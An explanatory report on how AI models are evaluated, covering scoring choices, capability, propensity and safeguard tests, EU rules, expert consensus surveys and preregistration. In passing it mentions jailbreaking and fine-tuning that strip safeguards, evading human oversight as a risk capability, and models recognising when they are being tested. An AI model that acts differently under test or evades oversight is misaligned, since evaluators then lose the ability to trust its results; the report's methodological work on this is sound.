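# What Evaluators of AI Models Agree On, and What Remains Unsettled

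## What an AI evaluation is and what its score is taken to show

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model, or of a product that contains one. It consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, a rule for scoring the answers and a claim that the score is meant to support. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, governments do so to judge risks to the public, and companies do so to decide what to buy. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society "to inform decisions about their use".

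Most evaluations today concern large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. The *model* is the trained network. People usually use it as part of a *system*, which also includes instructions, tools, safeguards and an interface. An *agent* is a model that works in steps, searching the web or running code and then choosing what to do next, and its *scaffold* is the software that runs those steps. A score always applies to the model combined with some of these other parts, even when headlines attribute it to the model alone.

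A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Each question or task in it is an *item*. Usage varies, though. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, "evaluation" means a single set of tasks, and a footnote warns that others often call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. (The Network, for short, brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

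### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether a model can tell if a policy covers a loss. That ability is a *construct*, meaning that an evaluator can't observe it directly and has to infer it from the model's answers. It is also vague, since it might include finding the right clause, applying the clause to the facts, and noticing when the policy does not settle the matter. The Network advises evaluators to decide first why they are running the test, and then to define precisely what they want to measure, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the component skills separately. An insurer that leaves out the unsettled cases will probably get a higher but less useful score.

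The insurer's staff then write 200 test items, each with an extract from a policy, a short account of a loss and three options: covered, not covered, or impossible to say. This format affects the score, because a model that guesses will get about a third of the items right. Open questions would make guessing less effective, but someone would have to judge the free-text answers, and the Network warns that a wish for automatic marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine marks easily. If the items are so easy that every good model answers nearly all of them correctly, the test cannot distinguish between those models. The model may also have seen the items in training if the staff copied them from the web.

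The evaluator then writes the prompt, which is the text that surrounds each item, and chooses the settings. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, can change accuracy by about five percentage points. The settings include temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers. The choice of provider also matters, because some companies host the same model with a lower limit on how much text it can process at once or with less precise arithmetic. All these choices raise the question of elicitation, which is how hard the evaluator should try to bring out the model's ability.

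The insurer puts each item to the model five times, collecting 1,000 answers, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. This happens even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Someone should read a sample of the answers, since the totals look the same whether the model lacked the ability, misread the instructions or declined to answer.

Grading can be difficult even with only three options. If the model replies "probably covered, subject to the excess", a strict program marks the answer wrong and a lenient one marks it right. For free text, evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that grades the first model's answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a judge from the same model family, since models tend to favour their own kind of output.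 It also separates the criterion (what makes an answer good) from the metric (the formula that turns judgements into a number). Evaluators who confuse the two cannot check whether the formula suits the goal.

Different formulas can give very different scores for the same 1,000 answers. Say the model answers 120 items correctly all five times, 40 items three times out of five, 20 items once, and 20 never. The share of correct answers is 74%. If the insurer takes the most common answer to each item, the score is 80%. If it requires all five answers to be correct, the score is 60%. If one correct answer in five is enough, a rule called pass@5, the score is 90%. An insurer that will ask the model once per claim should look at the 74%. Pass@5 makes sense where a user can try repeatedly and recognise success, as a hacker can, but it means almost nothing on three-option questions, because a model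 guessing at random would pass about 87% of the items.

The last step is to make a claim from the score, and the insurer has several to choose from. "The model gave the correct answer 74% of the time on these items, under these settings" reports an observation. "The model can tell whether a policy covers a loss" is about the construct, so it requires construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what it claims to measure. "The model will handle our customers' claims correctly" is broader and also requires external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test. Burden and colleagues found some evaluations in the literature that report observations and others that model constructs. The score alone supports only the observation, but its readers usually want one of the other two claims.

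### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The insurer's test measures a *capability*, what a model can do. The insurer might also test whether the model tends to invent a clause when a policy doesn't address some point. That is a *propensity*, what a model is inclined to do when nothing forces it either way. And the insurer might hire someone to try to persuade its customer chatbot to reveal other people's records, which would test the *safeguards*, the protections around the model.

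European regulators use much the same division. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, lists fourteen capabilities that may be sources of large-scale risk, including offensive hacking, operating autonomously and evading human oversight. A separate list of ten propensities includes discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" and a tendency to make things up. Tests of safeguards have their own heading, where the companies promise to test "under adversarial pressure". Examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get round a model's protections, and further training that removes them.

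The distinction matters because the same behaviour can count as success in one kind of test and failure in another. If a model refuses a request to write working attack software, a safeguard test records a success, while a capability test records a failure. The capability result is misleading because the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written the software. The Commission's chapter therefore provides for evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

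The kinds of test also differ in what their results can show. One genuine success shows that a model has a capability, but repeated failures may only mean that the evaluator used a poor prompt. A propensity is how often a model tends to do something, so a single example is weak evidence of it, and the test situations have to resemble the ones the model will meet. One successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, while a week without one shows only that these attackers didn't find any in the time they had. Capability evaluations also differ in purpose. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use the term for tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses use it for tests of whether a system can take over a task.

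### Who evaluates, and what they decide

Developers do much of the testing because they have the models first. Government institutes also test models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Independent evaluators work under contract or by invitation, and academics build many of the public benchmarks.

A test result can delay a model's release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the reason was the company's misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Amodei wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The finding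 that delayed the release was therefore about safeguards, though it mattered because the models had become more capable. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models.

Often the results leave more room for judgement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for models that can automate AI research. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company now publishes long written arguments about risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is in part a chain of numbered claims, including the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that evaluation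 awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. In such an argument, a test score is evidence for one premise, and the conclusion can be wrong for reasons no score would reveal.

In the European Union evaluation is a legal duty. The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them. The Code of Practice of July 2025 offers a voluntary way to comply, and its safety and security chapter contains the detailed requirements. Under Appendix 3 of that chapter, signatories undertake to run their evaluations with three qualities, which the European Commission defines in a glossary:

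- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. Large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test data out of training all count as evidence.
- External validity means that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company might support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.
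- Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these three qualities for European evaluations, along with a fourth, portability, which the appendix leaves out. The appendix also has no separate entry for construct validity, although an evaluation could satisfy a narrow reading of all three qualities and still measure the wrong thing.

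The appendix also sets conditions for testing. Signatories must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. Evaluation teams must have enough time, for example 20 working days for most risks. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified. These standards apply to the full assessment before a model goes on the market, not to lighter checks during development. The signatory then uses the results to decide whether to proceed, which it may do only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that underestimated the model.

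*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

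### The call for a science of evaluations

By January 2024, companies had begun to tie safety commitments to test results, and laws looked likely to follow. That month Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an essay arguing that these tests have to survive hostile scrutiny, because withholding a model can cost its developer a great deal of money and the developer may contest the decision in court. Apollo thought that current tests would not survive it. The essay cited research in which changing a prompt's format shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. It also noted that on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 under one method of prompting and lost to it under another, so the published scores could not show which model knew more.

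The essay compared the field to aviation, which began with pioneers trying to stay in the air, then developed informal norms, and after about 1960 had enforced standards backed by statistics. Apollo argued that a field is "ready for law" only at that last stage, when people agree on what a test measures and what follows from each result. The EU legislated before AI evaluation reached that stage. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency and parent body of CAISI, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The European Commission's power to fine took effect six months later.

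## How agreement among evaluators is measured

In January 2026, NIST wrote that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge. Checking that claim requires a definition of agreement. *Methodological consensus* means that most people with relevant expertise accept a certain way of evaluating as the right one. Common practice is what evaluators do, which can be quite different. For example, the literature recommends better reporting more often than anything else, yet *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the public results it examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. A recognised body adopts a formal standard by a set procedure, and the standard can bind people who disagree with it.

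A group can also agree and be wrong. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes scientific consensus from rigorous evidence and finds that AI policy has no mechanism for forming consensus. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, but the field has few ways of combining all this research. Even basic facts, such as what people use AI models for, remain poorly documented.

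### The Delphi survey of 2026

The most direct attempt to measure agreement on evaluation methods is a 2026 survey by the Evals-Consensus project. It used the Delphi method, which RAND, an American research institute, developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to test whether experts agree. Organisers write a list of statements, and experts rate them separately, usually without knowing who gave which answer. The organisers then show everyone how the group answered, and the experts rate the statements again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior auditor to contradict a famous professor. The feedback lets an expert with an unusual view and the rest of the group see each other's arguments.

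Surveys differ in how much feedback they give respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the organisers sent the experts histograms of the ratings, the written reasons for them, and summaries of those reasons. The method is meant to let experts change their ratings in response to good arguments, but an expert who sees only a histogram may just move towards the middle.

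The Evals-Consensus survey had two rounds and 121 participants in four groups: academics and civil society, AI labs and industry, auditors and third-party evaluators, and government institutes and regulators. The organisers preregistered the protocol, meaning they put their plan on record before collecting the answers. Organisers have to choose a threshold for "consensus", and if they choose it after seeing the results, they can make almost any list of practices look agreed or disputed. Preregistration lets readers see whether the organisers changed the threshold, though it doesn't make the threshold a good one.

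Agreement in a Delphi survey can rise between rounds because opponents drop out. Suppose 100 experts rate a practice, with 60 in favour and 40 against, and 20 of the opponents don't return for the second round. Support rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. Drop-out has exceeded 90% in some Delphi studies, and small panels are especially vulnerable to it. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round survey of 29 European experts on AI governance, the number of academics fell from eight to six. To tell whether experts changed their minds or opponents left, a reader needs to know how the same people answered in both rounds.

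That European survey was a Policy Delphi, a variant designed to find disagreement. Its first round aimed to find the issues the experts disagreed on most, and participants rated proposals separately for feasibility, desirability and importance. Separate ratings would be useful for evaluation methods too. An auditor might think that every benchmark should have a fresh set of secret items each year, but that nobody will pay for it. On a single scale of support, that auditor could give the same middling rating as someone who sees no point in secret items.

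### What the thresholds count

The Evals-Consensus survey defines two labels for agreement on a practice. Agreement is "broad" if at least 50% of every group rate the practice positively, and "strong" if more than 70% do so in two or more groups. The table applies these definitions to four invented practices. The average assumes groups of equal size, and the last column applies a simpler rule that requires at least 80% of the whole panel to be in favour.

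| Practice | Academics and civil society | Labs and industry | Auditors | Government | Average | Broad? | Strong? | 80% of panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 52% | 58% | 56% | Yes | No | No |
| B | 85% | 80% | 40% | 45% | 63% | No | Yes | No |
| C | 75% | 75% | 5% | 5% | 40% | No | Yes | No |
| D | 90% | 85% | 75% | 74% | 81% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under these definitions, a practice can have strong agreement without broad agreement, or broad without strong, although the words suggest that strong is a higher grade of broad. Practice B counts as strong although most auditors and most government evaluators did not support it. Practice C is an extreme case, since it counts as strong although 60% of the panel did not support it. Practice A has majority support in every group, but more than two in five participants did not rate it positively. Only a practice with both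 labels, like D, has the kind of support that most readers would take "consensus" to mean. Anyone who cites the survey should therefore give the four percentages along with the label.

Breaking the results down by group stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also gives a small group a veto over the "broad" label. If the government group had 16 members and nine did not support a practice that all 105 other participants supported, overall support would be 93% (112 of 121). The practice would still miss the label, because only 44% of the government group supported it. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the results will be used. Someone drafting rules that regulators must apply, for example, would want to know that most of the government group did not support the practice.

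Small groups also make the percentages unstable. If 121 people split evenly into four groups, each group has about 30 members, and one person changes its result by more than three percentage points. Suppose the participants were a random sample, and exactly 55% of the wider profession in each group supported a practice. A group of 30 would reach the 50% threshold about 77% of the time, but all four groups would reach it only about 35% of the time (0.77⁴). A practice with majority support in every group would miss the "broad" label in about two surveys out of three, so a result just below a threshold is poor evidence of disagreement.

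Other surveys use different thresholds. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a Delphi survey about how to report statistical studies of publications, used a nine-point scale and included an item if 80% of ratings fell between seven and nine. Its organisers note that 75% is a common threshold in the literature. They excluded an item if 80% of ratings fell between one and three, and items that met neither threshold in the first round went forward to the second. Using both thresholds distinguishes practices that experts reject from those on which they are split, which a rule that counts only positive ratings cannot do.

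The survey of AI risks defined consensus differently for its questions about who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to equal it. This rule measures how closely the answers cluster, wherever on the scale they fall, so there would be perfect consensus if every expert called an industry "minimally vulnerable". The Evals-Consensus thresholds measure support, so a practice that every expert rated as neutral would fail them despite complete agreement.

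### Where the statements came from

A Delphi panel can only rate the statements it receives, although participants can often comment or suggest others. The Evals-Consensus organisers drew on a systematic review of published advice, which Reuel and colleagues describe in an appendix to their paper. The reviewers started with 748 papers: 612 from an archive of preprints, the top 50 results from Google Scholar, 50 from the AI search tool Elicit, 27 that experts suggested and nine from the reference lists of other papers. They read the titles and abstracts to narrow these to 103, then read those in full and removed 48, half of them for being too narrow. Removing three duplicates left 52 papers, published between 2020 and 2025.

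All 27 papers suggested by experts and all nine found in reference lists passed the first screening, compared with 42 of the 612 preprints. This is unsurprising, since experts presumably suggest relevant papers, but it means that over a third of the papers the reviewers read in full came from personal recommendations or citations. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour well-known work over marginal views. The 52 papers also include earlier work by members of the review team, two reports by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the European Commission's safety and security chapter. Some participants may therefore have rated advice that they or their employers had helped to write.

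From the 52 papers the reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, warnings and other pieces of advice. Two people independently sorted each one by the kind of advice it gave, the stage of evaluation it concerned and its purpose, and a third person settled their disagreements. To measure how consistently they did this, the reviewers used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

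κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people agreed 96.7% of the time on whether an item was about evaluation, audit, governance or something else. Because 82% of the items were about evaluation, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 69% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.967 − 0.686) ÷ (1 − 0.686), or about 0.895, which is still very high. It shows that the categories were clear enough for two people to apply them in the same way. It doesn't measure whether the advice was good, and the reviewers' codebook states that the sorting concerns "not endorsement, correctness, or priority".

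The reviewers then compared seven evaluation frameworks and combined their elements into 11 categories. After experts commented, the reviewers regrouped these categories into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance, and reporting. The final version lists 32 practice areas, which matches the number of practices the Delphi participants rated.

This procedure affected what the survey could find. Of the 730 items, 44% concerned reporting and transparency, while only 5% concerned monitoring after release and 2% concerned the tools and technical setup for running tests. Just seven items were mainly about prompting and elicitation. Reuel and colleagues infer that people see the weaknesses of AI evaluation as failures of disclosure rather than of practice. Another explanation is that "report what you did" applies to nearly every paper, whereas advice about running a test is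 useful only to people who run that kind of test. The reviewers also left out advice specific to one class of evaluation, such as medical evaluations, and did not cover agent testing, where methods were only beginning to develop.

The reviewers also rejected ten papers because they came out before 2020, but researchers in language technology had by then spent decades arguing about how to grade machine translation and other generated text. The review probably misses much of that work, though it includes some indirectly through a 2023 survey by Gehrmann and colleagues of the obstacles to evaluating generated text. Experts may therefore have voted on questions that researchers in this older field had already worked through, without seeing their answers. In such a case, a divided vote could mean that the experts didn't know the earlier work, and they would need to read it, because voting again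 would not help.

### Negotiated statements and open letters

Governments have mostly looked for agreement by negotiating. The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, and early in 2026 they published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* calls the result a "preliminary consensus". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also records a point on which participants did not agree.

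A negotiated statement has no percentages. It represents institutes, so a member state whose experts are split counts the same as one whose experts are unanimous. Negotiators also tend to look for wording everyone can accept, which is often more general than what each of them wanted. If a practice is missing from the text, a reader can't tell whether the members rejected it, ran out of time or never discussed it. The list of open questions helps by showing some of the points they hadn't agreed on.

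These statements have one advantage over an anonymous survey, where participants can approve of a practice and never adopt it. The Network's members run evaluations themselves, so they can act on what they agree to. In July 2026 they turned part of their agreement into the Network's *Best Practice* guide. According to UK AISI, they planned to settle further practices, particularly for testing agents, after a meeting in Seoul.

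Counting each document as a separate vote would be a mistake, though. The Network's guide builds on the draft guidance that NIST published in January, and NIST links the Network's earlier statement to the work of its institute CAISI. If these texts all recommend the same thing, the agreement may reflect one group's judgement. The Delphi survey overlaps with them too, because one of its four groups included government institutes.

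The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a 2025 conference of AI safety researchers, records agreement on research priorities. Researchers can agree that a problem deserves study precisely because they disagree on how to solve it, so the document's support for better ways of assessing risk isn't evidence that they agree on any particular test.

Open letters are even weaker measures of agreement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls on all companies developing the most advanced models to let independent evaluators work inside their organizations. It says, among other conditions, that the companies should not own the evaluators or make payment depend on their findings. The signatures show that a sizeable group will defend these conditions in public, but not how many people read the letter and declined to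 sign. A hundred signatures would mean 10% support if 1,000 people had read it, but 91% if 110 had.

Evals-Consensus also used a signed public statement. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, the project released the statement with its guidance, and the signatories, who include individuals and organisations, indicate support across sectors. The signatures do show support in more than one sector, but the survey is needed to measure its extent within each sector because it also recorded the people who disagreed.

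### Objections to consensus as evidence

There is no complete list of AI evaluators from which to draw a random sample, so panels consist of people whom organisers find and who agree to take part. When Evals-Consensus was recruiting, the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) encouraged its readers to propose themselves. People who volunteer for a project to build consensus on evaluation practices probably care more than most about those practices, and may be more inclined to think that shared rules are possible. Busy engineers who see most of this work as paperwork are unlikely to complete two rounds of questions.

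The make-up of a panel can affect how much agreement a survey finds. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023), an earlier survey, asked experts about 50 practices for labs trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Experts broadly agreed overall, but those from the labs agreed significantly more, on average, than those from academia or civil society, so a panel with more lab staff would have reported more consensus. The *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, which presents two reviewers' assessments, praises the work but lists sampling bias among the survey's limitations.

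Reporting each group separately, as Evals-Consensus does, answers part of this objection because a large number of lab employees can't then hide the doubts of academics. But it can't correct for selection within a group, and it assumes that the groups are distinct. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, disputes that assumption for the AI Evaluator Forum, saying that its members have substantial ties to the AI industry through donors, foundations and staff who move between the two. The Forum has an independence standard, but Bak-Coleman argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

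Bak-Coleman is writing about the Forum, not the Delphi panel, and a tie to industry doesn't prove that it changed anyone's judgement. But the argument affects how to interpret "strong" agreement. Support for a practice from more than 70% of lab staff and more than 70% of outside evaluators is weaker evidence that the two groups independently agree if many of the outside evaluators used to work at the labs or hope to work there. Survey organisers could ask participants whether they have worked at a lab or hope to, then check whether the results change when they leave those participants out.

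Vague statements also attract support because of their wording. Hardly anyone would reject the advice to report how uncertain a score is. But suppose the insurance company from the earlier example had to give a 95% interval for its 74% score, and had to treat five answers to the same item as a cluster because they aren't independent. Some supporters of the general advice would object that this is too demanding or is the wrong calculation. The Unjournal's reviewers raised a related concern about the 2023 survey, that agreement in principle may not carry over to implementation. The Evals-Consensus statements may have the same problem, since they are derived from a review that deliberately left out narrow advice.

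General statements are still useful. Evaluators who agree on a principle can go on to argue about the details, while a survey that began with the details might find disagreement everywhere and miss the shared principle. If a practice can't win a majority even when described in general terms, the dispute is probably real, although someone should first check that participants understood the statement. Majority support for a general statement is much weaker evidence of agreement. A further round could test how much of that support remains when participants are offered two or three precise versions of each popular practice.

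The most serious objection is that agreement doesn't show that a practice works. Experts' opinions are some evidence, and Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability, shows when they are strong evidence. If each of 121 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If they all formed their opinion from the same paper, the majority is no more reliable than that paper. Evaluators read the same literature and attend the same workshops, so 121 participants amount to far fewer than 121 independent judgements.

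How much agreement matters depends on the practice. Conventions, such as which settings to list beside a score or what to call the parts of a test, work largely because people share them, so whether evaluators agree is much of what a reader needs to know. Other practices rest on a claim about cause and effect, which needs an experiment or at least a comparison. For example, many evaluators keep test items private so that a benchmark stays useful for longer. The February digest describes an analysis of 60 benchmarks, half of which were saturated, meaning that scores had risen so far that they no longer separated the best models. Private test sets gave no robust protection against saturation. A vote among experts would not have revealed this, though private test sets may still be worth having for other reasons, such as making cheating harder.

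## Practices evaluators agree on and practices that divide them

The Evals-Consensus survey asked 121 participants about 32 practices, and they reached consensus on 27. The five that fell short were preregistering design plans (which came close), externally verifiable checks before a run, data splits and holdouts, piloting with baseline calibration, and a task summary before use. Participants also rated 109 sub-items and reached consensus on 73.

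The practices passed more often (84%) than their sub-items (67%). Each practice had about 3.4 sub-items on average. If the five practices that failed had the average number, and all of their sub-items failed too, they would account for 17 of the 36 failed sub-items. The other 19 would belong to practices that passed, so evaluators probably disagree about how to carry out several practices that they accept in general.

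All five practices that failed to win agreement involve work before the main run. Participants did agree on some early steps, such as defining what a test measures, but those steps leave evaluators free to change their methods later. Preregistration and data splits limit that freedom, and outside checks and pilots take time that an evaluator with a week's access to a model may not have.

### What the agreed practices require

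Two of the practices evaluators agree on concern test design. The evaluator should define the construct, as the insurance company in the earlier example had to, and state the threat model, an account of how the ability could lead to harm. For example, a test might measure whether a model can find flaws in software. If the worry is an amateur who can't find flaws alone, the test should include easy flaws and prompts like those an amateur would write. If the worry is a criminal group that already finds flaws and wants to find them faster, the evaluator needs to compare the model's time and cost with those of skilled people.

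The evaluator should write the rubric before the run. The rubric sets out the possible marks and what an answer must contain to earn each one. The insurer's rubric would specify how to mark "probably covered, subject to the excess" before anyone knows which model gave that reply.

The evaluator should keep logs during the run. In its guide, the Network recommends labelling each log by purpose, so that a debugging run can't be mistaken for the final one. The labels also let a reader count the attempts that came before the published score.

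The remaining practices concern what evaluators tell others. Evaluators should quantify uncertainty, document failures, including their own, and give other teams what they need to repeat the test. If 50 of the insurer's 260 wrong answers were server errors, excluding them would raise the score from 74% to about 78%. Readers can judge that decision only if the report mentions the errors.

The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that the project's guidance also covers maintenance. For example, the Network recommends numbering the versions of a test and changing the first digit for any significant change in design, so that people know not to compare a score on version 1 with a score on version 2.

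### What governments treat as settled

In February 2026 the Network's members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI summarises. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they develop or run it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
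- report each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that non-specialists can understand;
- strengthen validity with uncertainty estimates and realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

The members also listed five open questions: whether evaluations should use risk models, what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems (though the members agreed that someone should).

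The *Best Practice* guide followed in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first, finished in time for the meeting in Seoul.

The guide is complete, but it covers only automated tests that already exist. The Network left out how to build a test and interpret its results. It also excluded tests of safeguards, agents and propensities, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The finding that delayed Anthropic's models in November concerned safeguards, so the guide would have been little help with it.

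National institutes in Singapore, France and Canada have since each published an answer to one of the open questions. Singapore's is about testing systems, and France's is about priorities. Canada's, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from the country's industry department, ISED, and proposes disclosure principles for all kinds of evaluators. Each answer is the view of a single institute, and no member has yet published an answer to the questions about risk models and report templates.

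NIST released AI 800-2, the draft behind the guide, on 30 January 2026 and took comments on it until 31 March. It does not appear to have issued a final version since. The draft is voluntary and has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging. Their answers would be useful evidence of agreement, but NIST does not plan to publish them.

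At least one comment is public. In it, a group at Princeton argued that the draft focuses too much on capability and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. The group noted that an earlier NIST framework makes "valid and reliable" the basis of every other quality of a trustworthy AI system. On the insurer's test, two models could both score 74%, one by getting the same 148 of 200 items right every time and the other by getting different items right on each attempt. Staff could learn which claims to keep away from the first model, but they couldn't do that with the second.

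In August NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, for assessments that an organisation adapts to its own use of AI. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) asks for comments on the definitions of "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification", so even the basic vocabulary is not fixed.

CAISI, part of NIST, has also published a list of 21 open questions, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* by Keller, Steed and Bergman. The largest of its three groups is about whether tests measure what evaluators think they measure and whether the results apply elsewhere, including how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. The second is about interpretation, including how to combine the results of different evaluations. The third is about measuring AI in real settings, such as whether it helps people carry out laboratory work.

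The table compares these sources on seven practices.

| Practice | Evals-Consensus survey | Network, February | Network, July | CAISI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Agreed | Agreed | Recommended | Asks how |
| State a threat model | Agreed | Open question | Suggested for indirect measures | Not listed |
| Quantify uncertainty | Agreed | Agreed | Recommended | Asks how |
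| Allow replication | Agreed | Agreed | Recommended | Asks what to report |
| Preregister the plan | Narrowly missed | Objectives only | "Best practice", in the glossary | Not listed |
| Tune and report on separate items | Missed, as "data splits and holdouts" | Not listed | Recommended | Not listed |
| Pilot the test | Missed, with "baseline calibration" | Not listed | Recommended | Asks which baselines to use |

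The sources are compatible on quantifying uncertainty, defining constructs, and reporting methods. For example, evaluators can agree that every score needs an error margin while CAISI asks how to identify and measure everything that contributes to the error.

The survey's participants accepted threat models and the Network's members did not, but the reservation UK AISI reports is narrow. It is that some evaluations, such as runs on public benchmarks, don't set out to measure risk. An insurer choosing between two models has no attacker in mind and would gain little from inventing one. A rule that evaluators should state a threat model whenever they draw a conclusion about risk would meet that objection and still cover the tests where a missing threat model does the most damage.

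### Preregistration

A preregistered plan for a test would include the scoring formula. The insurer's 1,000 answers gave a score of 60%, 74%, 80% or 90%, depending on the formula. If the insurer chose the formula afterwards, it could defend any of these scores, and readers wouldn't know that it had seen the other three. Three possible prompts and two ways of treating unclear replies would bring the number of possible headline scores to 24.

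The Network calls preregistration "best practice" and describes a demanding version of it, in which evaluators document, review, revise and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. Drafting the report early makes them decide which tables it will contain before they have any results. But this description appears only in the guide's glossary, and the steps in the main text don't include preregistration.

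The Network's version also differs from the usual one in medicine, where researchers post a dated plan on a public register. A team could follow the glossary and keep its approved plan private. That would still discourage the team from changing its plan to suit the results, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had. Some of the survey's participants may have had a public register, a bigger commitment, in mind when they rated "preregistering design plans". The guide also represents only government institutes, one of the survey's four groups, so the institutes could favour preregistration even if the participants as a whole did not agree on it.

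The best argument against preregistration is that elicitation takes trial and error. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators have to try different prompts, and they can't register the best one before they find it. The Network itself advises evaluators to adjust prompts over successive runs where the objective requires it, and to refine rubrics after seeing early answers.

This is a good argument against fixing every detail, but evaluators can instead register how they will search for a prompt. The insurer could commit to trying up to 20 prompts on 140 of its items, choosing the one with the highest share of correct answers, and running it once on the other 60. It could still find a good prompt, but it could no longer choose the scoring formula or the items after seeing the final score.

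Some testing is also exploratory, and people who probe a new model for surprising behaviour can't say in advance what would surprise them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a sensible compromise for academic work: publish such results, but present them as exploratory or preliminary. It recommends that journals and conferences at least ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers should also ask how many configurations the authors tried.

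Preregistration matters most in randomised trials that compare people working with and without an AI model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) bases its guidance for these trials on methods from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. If a trial measures 20 independent outcomes and the model affects none of them, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Repeating the trial to check would mean recruiting all the participants again. A benchmark run is much cheaper to repeat, so other teams can catch some cherry-picking later if they have the test items.

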